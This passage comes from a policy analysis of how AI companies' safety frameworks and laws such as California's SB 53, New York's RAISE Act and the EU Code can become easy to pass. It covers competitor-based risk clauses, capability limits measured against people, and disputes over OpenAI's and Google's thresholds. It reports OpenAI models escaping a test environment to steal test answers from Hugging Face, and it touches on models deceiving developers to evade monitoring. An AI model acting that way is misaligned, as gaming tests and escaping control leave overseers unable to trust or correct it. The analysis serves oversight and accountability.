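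Anthropic judged in November 2026, as Zinner reported, that it had met its threshold, so the looser baseline did not make the threshold impossible to meet. But an outsider would have struggled to predict that judgment from the published text without knowing what rate of progress the company expected.

### Rules that cover only the most advanced models

Comparisons can also determine whether a rule applies to a model. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, among them a promise to test models before release. Commitments about particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. The threshold was fixed if "current" meant July 2023, but it moved with the industry if "current" meant the day of release. Under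 the second reading, if the strongest released model scores 100 and a company has built one that scores 105, the company has committed to testing it. If a competitor then releases a model that scores 106, the commitment no longer covers the company's model, even though that model hasn't changed.

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If the leading companies' models were all equally powerful, the Act would cover them all because each would match the frontier, while a White House line that moved with the frontier would cover none of them because none would exceed it. The strongest model always matches itself, so this definition never exempts it, whereas the same self-comparison in a safety test would guarantee a pass.

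A model could still fall out of the Act's definition as the frontier advances, no matter how dangerous it remained. Legislators added a threshold that does not depend on other models. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a figure the European Commission can change.

### Competitors as the baseline

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these referred, openly or by implication, to marginal risk compared with competitors' models.

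| Company | Point of comparison | What the comparison allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A rival at or near a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Lowering its own required safeguards |
| OpenAI | A rival's system with "High" or "Critical" capability and no comparable safeguards | Lowering its safeguards, provided they stay stronger than the rival's |
| Google DeepMind | Public models with similar capabilities and weaker security | Lowering its recommended level of security |
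| Meta | The world without the particular model | Treating a model as below the critical threshold if the harm would happen anyway |
| Microsoft | Current tools, including models that anyone can download | Considering only the extra capability |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Counting only the extra help |

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", and the company broadened it in October 2024. The other five companies introduced their clauses between February and April 2025. They may have followed Anthropic's example, though the same competitive pressures could have led them all to the idea.

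Meta's version shows how a comparison with other models can become impossible to fail. A model met the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose Meta and a rival have each released a model that would let a terrorist group build a weapon. If either company withdrew its model, the group would use the other's. Neither model is essential, so neither meets the threshold, even though withdrawing both would prevent the attack. A model therefore passes more easily when other dangerous models are available. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

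The brief compares this kind of reasoning to an asbestos case. A worker was exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two was enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway from exposure at the other mines. Some courts would hold every owner liable, because otherwise the victim could not recover damages from any of them.

To justify lowering its safeguards, a company would have to establish that the rival's model has crossed a danger threshold, that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards, and that weakening its own would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues expect all three to be hard to establish. Companies struggle to tell whether even their own models have crossed a threshold. In 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model had definitely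 crossed the relevant one. Companies know much less about a rival's model, and the rival may exaggerate its abilities in public while keeping some of its safeguards secret. Overrating a rival's abilities or underrating its safeguards makes the rival look more dangerous than it is, so either mistake helps a company that wants to lower its own safeguards.

Even with perfect information, total risk stays the same only under particular conditions. For deliberate misuse, attackers must know about the rival's riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. An attacker who has never heard of the rival's model might well use a famous one whose maker has just weakened its safeguards. Accidents depend on how many people are exposed, so if another chatbot begins to give harmful medical advice, more people will receive it.

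The argument may be weakest for loss of control. In the brief's example, a risky model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, and a similar model could double that probability. If ten companies each released such a model and the chances were independent, the probability of at least one escape would be 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰), yet the tenth company could truthfully report that it was adding less than one percentage point.

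### How small increases compound

Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which competitor clauses could erode safety standards. One careless company could lead others to suddenly lower their safeguards to keep up. Standards could also decline gradually, as each company allows a small increase in risk that looks reasonable by itself.

Gradual increases in permitted risk are easy to underestimate because they compound. If each of ten rounds permits 10% more risk than the last, the level more than doubles by the eighth round and ends at 2.6 times the start. A company that compared each release only with its previous one would find a 10% increase every time. At 5% a round the final level would be 1.6 times the start, and at 20% it would be 6.2 times. Because the allowance is a percentage, the permitted steps grow with the risk, unlike a fixed allowance of ten points per release.

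OpenAI's clause limits how far risk can rise by requiring the company to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Its risk can therefore approach the rival's level but not exceed it. If every company followed this rule with accurate information, risk could rise no higher than the level of the first company to weaken its safeguards, though that level could still be very high. The limit fails if companies overestimate one another's risk. A company that overestimates its rival's risk by 10% and settles just below the estimate ends up nearly 10% riskier than the rival really is. If the companies keep responding to each other this way, ten rounds again multiply the risk by about 2.6.

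Other industries also compare themselves with competitors, but usually to raise standards. The GAMAB principle in European transport regulation, named from the French for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. Williams and colleagues doubt that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They find a partial parallel in biological research, where work on a virus that many laboratories already hold may add relatively little risk. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, unlike AI companies.

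### The collective-action defence

Anthropic gave the fullest defence of conditional safeguards in Version 3.0, arguing that the world's risk depends on every developer. If one company paused to build safeguards while others continued without them, it argued, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

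In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) also admitted that its earlier thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they posed little risk, but the same tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Some of the safeguards it might need later were beyond any one company. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged its highest level of security for model files "currently not possible". Defining the future safeguards to make compliance easy would have created a trivially satisfiable criterion. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have done this, but said it would undermine the spirit of the policy. It openly weakened its promise instead, which at least let critics see what had changed.

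As Williams and Freund explain, before the change Anthropic started from a high level of future safeguards and reserved the right to lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now starts from a lower level and will add stronger safeguards if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead. It also dropped its implied commitment to pause when it could not keep risks acceptable, but kept the protections already in place, such as filters against requests for help with biological weapons.

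The old and new policies differ when a company lacks good evidence about its rivals' safeguards, which the GovAI brief suggests will be most of the time. In that situation, the company kept its own safeguards high under the old policy but keeps them at the lower level under the new one. When rivals' safeguards are known, both policies seem to require strong safeguards if rivals have them and possibly weaker ones if they do not.

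Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy sets demanding conditions for delaying development of "highly capable" models, those that meet the threshold for automated research. Anthropic will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay to match its competitors' precautions if it has strong evidence that *all* competitors that have such models, or soon will, can make strong safety arguments of their own. One careless competitor is enough to cancel that commitment. If five competitors each had an independent 80% chance of being careful, the chance that all five were careful would be only 33%. Otherwise, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause but does not promise one.

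Anthropic attached several safeguards to the use of marginal risk. In its regular risk reports, it must acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If the company judges that the industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with competitors, it must explain how its models and precautions compare with theirs, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to hold the company to its public mission, must all approve.

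These requirements make it harder to hide a large total risk behind a small increase. A company that had to announce "the risk is high, and we are proceeding" would provoke a public argument that it could avoid by saying only "our model adds little." But disclosure does not make a model fail, and unless Anthropic is well ahead or all its relevant competitors are careful, the policy sets no level of absolute risk at which the company must stop.

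Critics and sympathisers partly agree about this. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for admitting that it would not keep its old promises, but predicts that the conduct of other companies will become a "basically universal excuse" for going ahead. He promises to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause. Williams and Freund were also negative at first but became more positive, mainly because they thought the risk reports and a new public list of safety goals would make the company more transparent. They think that keeping the old promise with its escape clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the transparency.

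The defence depends on how much a company can do alone. *Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026) examined fifty older mechanisms for controlling risks and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. The sample may leave out unilateral efforts that failed and left little record, but the finding is evidence against the idea that a safeguard is pointless until everyone has it.

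*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, which the company said came at "a real competitive cost". *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would not use a new frontier model for research into improving later models during the first 14 days after training it. This rule does not depend on what competitors do, and an outsider with access to Anthropic's records could check whether the company had followed it. Two weeks is short, though Amodei had also discussed a period of more than 60 days. These examples show that companies can delay briefly without waiting for their rivals, but they are little evidence about whether a company could pause for a year.

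### The tugs without radios

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), American courts considered whether an industry's habits can excuse its members. In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when they met a gale off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. Other tugs had received storm warnings by radio and taken shelter, but neither of these two had a working radio. Only one company on that coast regularly supplied its tugs with radios, so the tugs' owner had done no less than most of the trade.

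Judge Learned Hand, writing for the federal appeals court in New York, held the owner liable anyway. He accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A trade could not set its own tests, however persuasive its customs, and courts had the final say on what care required. His reasoning applies to an entire industry the answer that English judges gave to the haystack's owner. If custom were the standard, a trade in which nobody carried radios would always pass, since each owner would be as careful as the rest.

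Anthropic's defence partly answers Hand. A radio protects a tug's barges whether or not other tugs have one, whereas a filter against requests for help with weapons may achieve little if attackers can get the same help from a rival. Radios were also cheap and on sale, unlike some of the security that Anthropic says it would need. The answer is much weaker for accidents and loss of control, because containment, like the radio, is useful whatever others do. A company that prevents its own model from escaping has removed one source of danger.

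Hand could also rely on a court to set the standard that the trade had not. If no outside body sets one for AI companies, each can keep using the others as an excuse, which is one argument for common thresholds across the industry. Courts may eventually step in after an accident. Williams and colleagues suggest that a company would struggle to claim the harm was unforeseeable if it had recognised the risk, built safeguards against it and later weakened them because of a competitor.

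### Limits relative to people

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. They argue, in a passage Reece quotes, that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could therefore change as confidence in safety techniques increases "and as human capabilities grow".

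If the danger lies in the gap in capability between an AI and the people who oversee it, it makes sense to limit that gap and to allow a more capable AI when people become better overseers. But people's capabilities could grow through better education or through help from AI. In the second case, the AI would help to set the limit on its own capabilities.

Suppose that people score h on an ability scale without AI, and an AI may score at most k times as much. If the AI's score is A, the rule is A ≤ kh. With h = 100 and k = 3, the limit is 300. Now suppose that evaluators test people with AI assistance, and each point of AI ability adds a points to the human score. Measured human ability becomes h + aA, and the rule becomes A ≤ k(h + aA), or equivalently A(1 − ka) ≤ kh.

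| Points people gain for each point of AI ability (a) | Highest score the AI may have |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 0.1 | 429 |
| 0.2 | 750 |
| 0.3 | 3,000 |
| One third or more | No limit |

Once people gain a third of a point for each point of AI ability, 1 − ka falls to zero and the criterion becomes trivial, because no AI can exceed the limit, however capable it is. Smaller gains also raise the limit considerably. If people gain 0.2 points for each point of AI ability, the AI may be 7.5 times as able as unaided people, although the rule still permits it to be only three times as able as the AI-assisted people whom evaluators tested.

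There is a reasonable case for counting some assistance, since people oversee complicated systems with tools, and someone with a trustworthy monitoring program can supervise a more capable AI than someone without one. But if the help comes from the AI under supervision, or from a closely related system with the same faults, people appear able to control the AI only because they rely on it. Evaluators could avoid this by testing people without AI, or with the tools of a fixed year, as the biology thresholds do. Unaided ability can also change. If people lost skills by leaving their work to AI and h fell from 100 to 80, the limit would drop from 300 to 240.

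OpenAI suggested measuring AI ability by perplexity, which *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) had proposed a week earlier as a shared measure for developers. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. To calculate it, evaluators take the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next, average the logarithms of these probabilities, reverse the sign and take the exponential. A perplexity of 8 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower scores mean better prediction, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

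Perplexity describes only the model, so showing how far the model is from people would take another measure. People's own perplexity would not work, because Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next piece of text better than people did.

A fixed minimum perplexity would also become more permissive over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that the score covers only the first phase of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and that companies' scores are hard to compare because they divide up and select text differently. OpenAI's published figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He infers that nearly all the progress in between came from training after that first phase.

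Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among freely downloadable reasoning models whose first phase of training had reached the same perplexity, scores on an index of many benchmarks rose 52% as fast as those of the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading models gained ten points a year, models held at one perplexity would gain about five. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading companies' private models, especially if a limit pushed them to put all their effort into later training. A threshold can therefore stay fixed while the danger it permits increases.

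Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman, in OpenAI's proposal, do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen if one did not. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". He is right about the present, since no system can fail a limit that nobody has set. But a limit can change and still rule something out, as "no worse than last year" does. Altman and Brockman want companies to agree on the limits. This would prevent a single developer from choosing a number to suit its latest model, but the industry as a whole could still do so, which was Hand's objection to letting a trade set its own tests.

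Constantin reports that the proposal's first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This condition may be the most promising part of the proposal. Evaluators could plant faults in a model's work and count how many the monitors miss. People might fail that test even if their measured abilities had grown a lot.

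## Rules that the developer writes, interprets and rewrites

In the case of the tugs without radios, a court set a standard that the towing trade had not set for itself. For AI, California, New York and the European Union mostly expect developers instead to publish a safety framework and then follow it, so each company decides much of what its legal duty requires.

A company passes this kind of criterion if its conduct matches the rules it wrote. It can fail by breaking those rules, but if it knows roughly how it will behave, it can make the criterion trivial by writing rules to match. How easily it can do this depends on how much of the rules' content the law dictates.

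### California's SB 53

The main duties in SB 53 apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, according to the unofficial copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

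The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, but the company decides what each approach is. It could cover the use of outside assessors, for instance, by writing that it hires them when it thinks they would help. The other nine subjects are the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the review before a release or extensive internal use, the security of unreleased models, the handling of incidents, the risks of using models inside the company, outside standards and best practices, revisions of the framework, and internal governance.

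The statute itself defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The definition excludes information that the public can already get in similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore cannot discount dangerous information on the grounds that a rival's model also provides it, though the competitor clauses in some frameworks might allow this.

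A company must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. Nobody has to approve the change, and the new version may be weaker. On a literal reading, a company could relax a rule, act under the relaxed rule the next day, and tell the public four weeks later.

There are four ways to incur a penalty:

- failing to publish or send a required document, such as the framework or the report that must accompany a new model;
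- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about compliance with the framework;
- failing to report a critical safety incident, normally within 15 days;
- failing to comply with the company's own framework.

Only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum of $1 million per violation applies to all four.

SB 53's rule on misleading statements exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Menlove, the owner of the haystack, asked the court to accept good faith alone. SB 53 also requires reasonableness, which a court would judge for itself. The exemption covers only statements, so a company that sincerely misread its framework could still be liable for failing to follow it.

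The duty to report incidents is narrow. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, or if the event qualifies in another way, for example because the model deceived its developer to get round monitoring and materially increased catastrophic risk. The statute partly makes up for this by protecting employees who assess catastrophic risks if they report serious dangers or violations to the Attorney General, so the state can learn things that a company has chosen not to publish.

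### New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further and would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Unreasonable" is vague, but a judge could have applied it regardless of what the developer had promised.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, removed the ban. They also replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE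 Act to Align More Closely with California*. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the Act now closely follows California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The most important difference from California is that New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad powers to make and enforce rules. No California agency has a general power to decide what a framework must contain. Developers would lose some of their freedom to write the standard if the New York department set minimum contents for frameworks, but they would keep it if the department made rules only about filing procedures.

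The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. A provider that signs the Code's safety chapter must write a framework covering at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the provider defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do. It must then explain how it uses these tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin and not proceed if the risk is unacceptable.

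At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so the standard depends on the model. This is reasonable because a scale cannot measure further danger once a model has passed its top tier. But the provider can meet this requirement by adding a new top tier whenever a model reaches the old one, and the provider also decides which tier is too dangerous.

The European Commission can dispute that decision. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. Three percent of $20 billion is $600 million, 600 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

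| Rule | What the authorities fix | What the company chooses |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Ten subjects to cover, the definition of catastrophic risk, publication, honesty, incident reports | Thresholds, safeguards, the role of outside assessors, and when to change them |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same, plus any rules the Department of Financial Services makes | The same, unless those rules limit the choice |
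| EU Code | Four risks to cover, measurable tiers, a safety margin, a duty to hold back if risk is unacceptable | Where the tiers lie and how much risk is acceptable, subject to challenge by the Commission |

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but it could not rule this out because the model had passed all three tests that served as warning signs. It therefore chose the cautious rating.

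OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has a table that explains the risk behind each rating and lists the safeguards that follow from it. For High cybersecurity capability, the list includes safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", meaning protections against a model that deceives or sabotages the company using it. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the new model only after the fact, and it concedes in the system card that this would not have been adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment.

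The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and so might have broken SB 53. It read the table as requiring the safeguards for any model with a High rating. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI called this a misreading and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy. The framework defines this as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

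The phrase OpenAI relied on, "in conjunction with", appears in the table's column about risk. According to that column, a model that could bypass OpenAI's controls would be especially dangerous in conjunction with long-range autonomy. The list of safeguards has no such condition.

There is a fair argument for OpenAI's reading. The table describes the safeguards as "risk-specific", and in this row misalignment safeguards address the risk that involves autonomy. The rule's meaning was also uncertain before any product depended on it. In April 2025, the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* summarised the rule as "probably" requiring misalignment safeguards.

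The Midas Project's reading nevertheless fits the text better. Other safeguards in the list have their own conditions, such as "for external deployment", so a condition about autonomy would naturally have appeared there too. The framework also has a separate table of claims that OpenAI can use to show it is protected against a misaligned model, including the claim that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. This suggests that a lack of autonomy was something for OpenAI to demonstrate in a safeguards report, whereas OpenAI reads it as a reason not to need the safeguards at all.

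The two readings therefore lead to different results when nobody knows how autonomous a model is, as was the case in February. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The other evidence was mixed. Testers at a US government centre found that the model kept making progress on hard cybersecurity tasks over tens of hours, but it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that Irregular, a security company, gave it. OpenAI treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy, which it could not measure well, even though it had treated the model as having a cybersecurity capability that it could not rule out.

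OpenAI published its interpretation in the system card for the model it was needed for. The company admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in a future version. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not seem ambiguous to him. Gallagher, whose article presents the Midas Project's findings, reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion, and points out that no independent body could have settled the question before release.

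It is also unclear whether SB 53 obliged OpenAI to follow the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's undated *Frontier Governance Framework* describes itself as the company's framework under the Californian law. If it already was that framework in February, breaching the Preparedness Framework would not by itself have breached the duty to comply, although a misleading statement about how OpenAI managed catastrophic risk could still have been unlawful.

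### What the regulator did next

In February, California's Department of Justice declined to confirm or deny that it was investigating, and it has announced no decision about GPT-5.3-Codex. In July 2026, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …*, quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, who argued that a model able to do this clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now.

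Johnston and others also thought the models had crossed the higher "Critical" threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards. The wording of this threshold also left room for argument, because one route to it requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnston noted that the flaws in the Hugging Face attack might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not say in July whether the threshold applied, but in August it reported that another model, Astra, might meet it. By then OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

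Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the attack in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He announced a lawsuit on 16 November. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that he accuses OpenAI of obstructing his inquiries and withholding details of other incidents. The state says the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

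The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still be relevant, because California's unfair competition law allows claims based on breaches of other statutes. The complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own words, alleging that the company misled the public about its precautions and failed to follow its internal policies. For the nuisance claim, a court would ask how much danger OpenAI's testing created for other people, and OpenAI could not answer simply by showing that it had obeyed its framework.

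### Google's new cyber threshold

A company can also avoid an awkward result by changing the rule before it applies. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, two months before it released Gemini 3 Pro. Under the previous version, a model reached the cybersecurity threshold if it significantly helped with high-impact attacks and cut their overall cost, in money or other resources, by a factor of ten or more. Under the new version, it must help with such attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

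Suppose a model reduces the cost of an attack from $1 million to $80,000. That 12.5-fold reduction meets the old threshold. Whether it meets the new one depends on Google's estimate of how many more attacks would follow and how much damage they would do. The new wording can also be stricter. A model that made attacks only five times cheaper would fall short of the old threshold, but it could meet the new one if thousands of criminals used it. The change mainly affects outside researchers, who could measure a reduction in cost by experiment but have much less to go on when disputing a company's forecast of harm.

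The timing is grounds for suspicion, because Google had already reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early-warning level for the old threshold, so it knew that a stronger model might cross it. But the same revision also put the threshold for biological and chemical weapons in similar terms and added a new one for harmful manipulation, and Google didn't need to do either just to get Gemini 3 Pro past a cybersecurity rule. There are also good reasons to define danger by expected harm. The two texts and their dates are not enough to establish which motive prevailed.

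Judging Gemini 3 Pro by both the old and new definitions of the threshold would show whether the revision changed the verdict, whatever Google's motive. If the model would also have stayed below the old threshold, the revision made no difference to its release. Google reported that the model had reached the early-warning level but not the threshold as now defined. It did not publish a verdict under the old definition.

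In February 2026, a dispute arose over a rule that Google had left unchanged. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Gallagher reports that an updated version of Gemini's Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had carried out further evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had run on the new model from the start, which would explain the higher score, but Google had not confirmed this.

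xAI's framework contained an unusually clear rule, against deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK honesty benchmark. By Gallagher's account, the company released a model with a score of 71.9% one week later and explained that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. A precise number did not help when the company could also decide which models the number covered.

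### How much the frameworks contain

Companies largely choose what to write in their frameworks. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria for identifying, analysing and treating risks and for governing the whole process. The best framework earned about a third of the available points and the worst less than a tenth.

The researchers also calculated that a company adopting the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score just over half the available points, about three times the median of 18%. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying one another, and none could plausibly call the practices unworkable, since at least one competitor had already committed to each. But they would still miss nearly half the points, because no company had adopted the practices that would earn them. SB 53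 asks developers how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", which would not include a practice that the whole industry neglects.

These scores measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. They also describe a single moment. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index highlighted commitments that companies had weakened since first publishing them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its implied promise to pause.

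### Two theories of self-written rules

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer made the classic case for letting companies write such rules. A government can require a particular technology, such as a chimney filter. It can limit results, such as the amount of smoke. Or it can require each firm to study its own hazards and plan how to control them. Coglianese and Lazer argue that planning requirements work best when firms differ too much for one technology to suit them all and when results are hard to measure. Food safety was one of their main examples, because staff at a meat plant know their production line better than any inspector does, and inspectors cannot test every cut of meat.

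Both conditions seem to hold for AI. Developers build different systems, methods change within months, and nobody can directly measure the chance of a catastrophe. Gallagher notes that the policy analyst Dean Ball has defended SB 53 on similar grounds, arguing that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. There is also some evidence that planning requirements change behaviour. Lori Bennear found in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) that factories in US states that required pollution-prevention plans reduced their toxic releases more than factories elsewhere.

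Coglianese and Lazer warned that where private and public interests diverge, firms may plan badly or fail to carry out their plans, so governments need to watch them closely. The US meat rules that took effect in the late 1990s combined each plant's own plan with government tests for salmonella, although a federal appeals court later held that officials could not use those results to close a plant. Bennear could likewise compare factories by the pounds of chemicals they reported. Regulators of advanced AI have no equally good measure of safety. That is a reason to let companies write their own plans, but it also makes good plans hard to tell from bad ones.

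The sociologist Lauren Edelman spent decades studying how employers and courts interpreted American civil rights law, which banned discrimination at work without saying in detail what employers had to do about it. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, special offices and grievance procedures. Personnel specialists promoted these as protection against lawsuits when, as Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger showed in 1999, courts had given the idea little support. Judges then began to accept it. In 1998 the Supreme Court allowed employers to defend themselves against some harassment claims partly by showing that the employee had not used their complaints procedure.

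In a later study, Edelman and colleagues examined about a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to treat such structures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, meaning that regulated organisations gradually supply the meaning of the law that regulates them. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, since employers, lawyers and judges can each adopt what looks like normal good practice.

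SB 53 shortens the process because legislators had companies write the rules from the start. A court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care might then look at what most frameworks contain, which would reflect the industry's own habits. This is still a prediction, since Edelman's evidence comes from employment law and no court has yet ruled on an AI framework. Under both theories, preventing this outcome would require someone outside the company to check whether its procedures reduce the danger, as well as whether they exist.

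### Whether enforcement rewards weaker promises

If a company must keep every promise it publishes, and the law gives no credit for promising more, promising less seems safest. Suppose a framework contains 40 promises that an outsider could check, and the company has a 5% chance of breaking each one in a given year. It should expect two violations that year, which could cost up to $2 million. With four promises, it should expect 0.2 violations and a cost of at most $200,000.

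The fines create only a small incentive, because the $1.8 million saved is less than 0.4% of the revenue of even the smallest company these duties cover. The publicity, the legal fees and the documents a lawsuit would expose probably matter more.

One piece of evidence is Gallagher's report that, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy. She says the new document was much thinner and set out tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, so hostility to the law does not explain the choice. However, Gallagher writes as a critic, and a company might keep its legal document thin for an innocent reason, such as wanting to set itself ambitious goals without making every missed goal an offence.

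OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, a legal document, describes its second and third cybersecurity tiers in almost the same words as the High and Critical thresholds in the company's Preparedness Framework. Under the Preparedness Framework, a High rating leads to a list of specific safeguards and a Critical rating to a halt in development. The legal document's mitigation section ties no specific safeguard to either tier. In that section, OpenAI promises to apply "appropriate" measures and not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels. The section omits the safeguard at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, so critics relying on it would have had a much weaker case.

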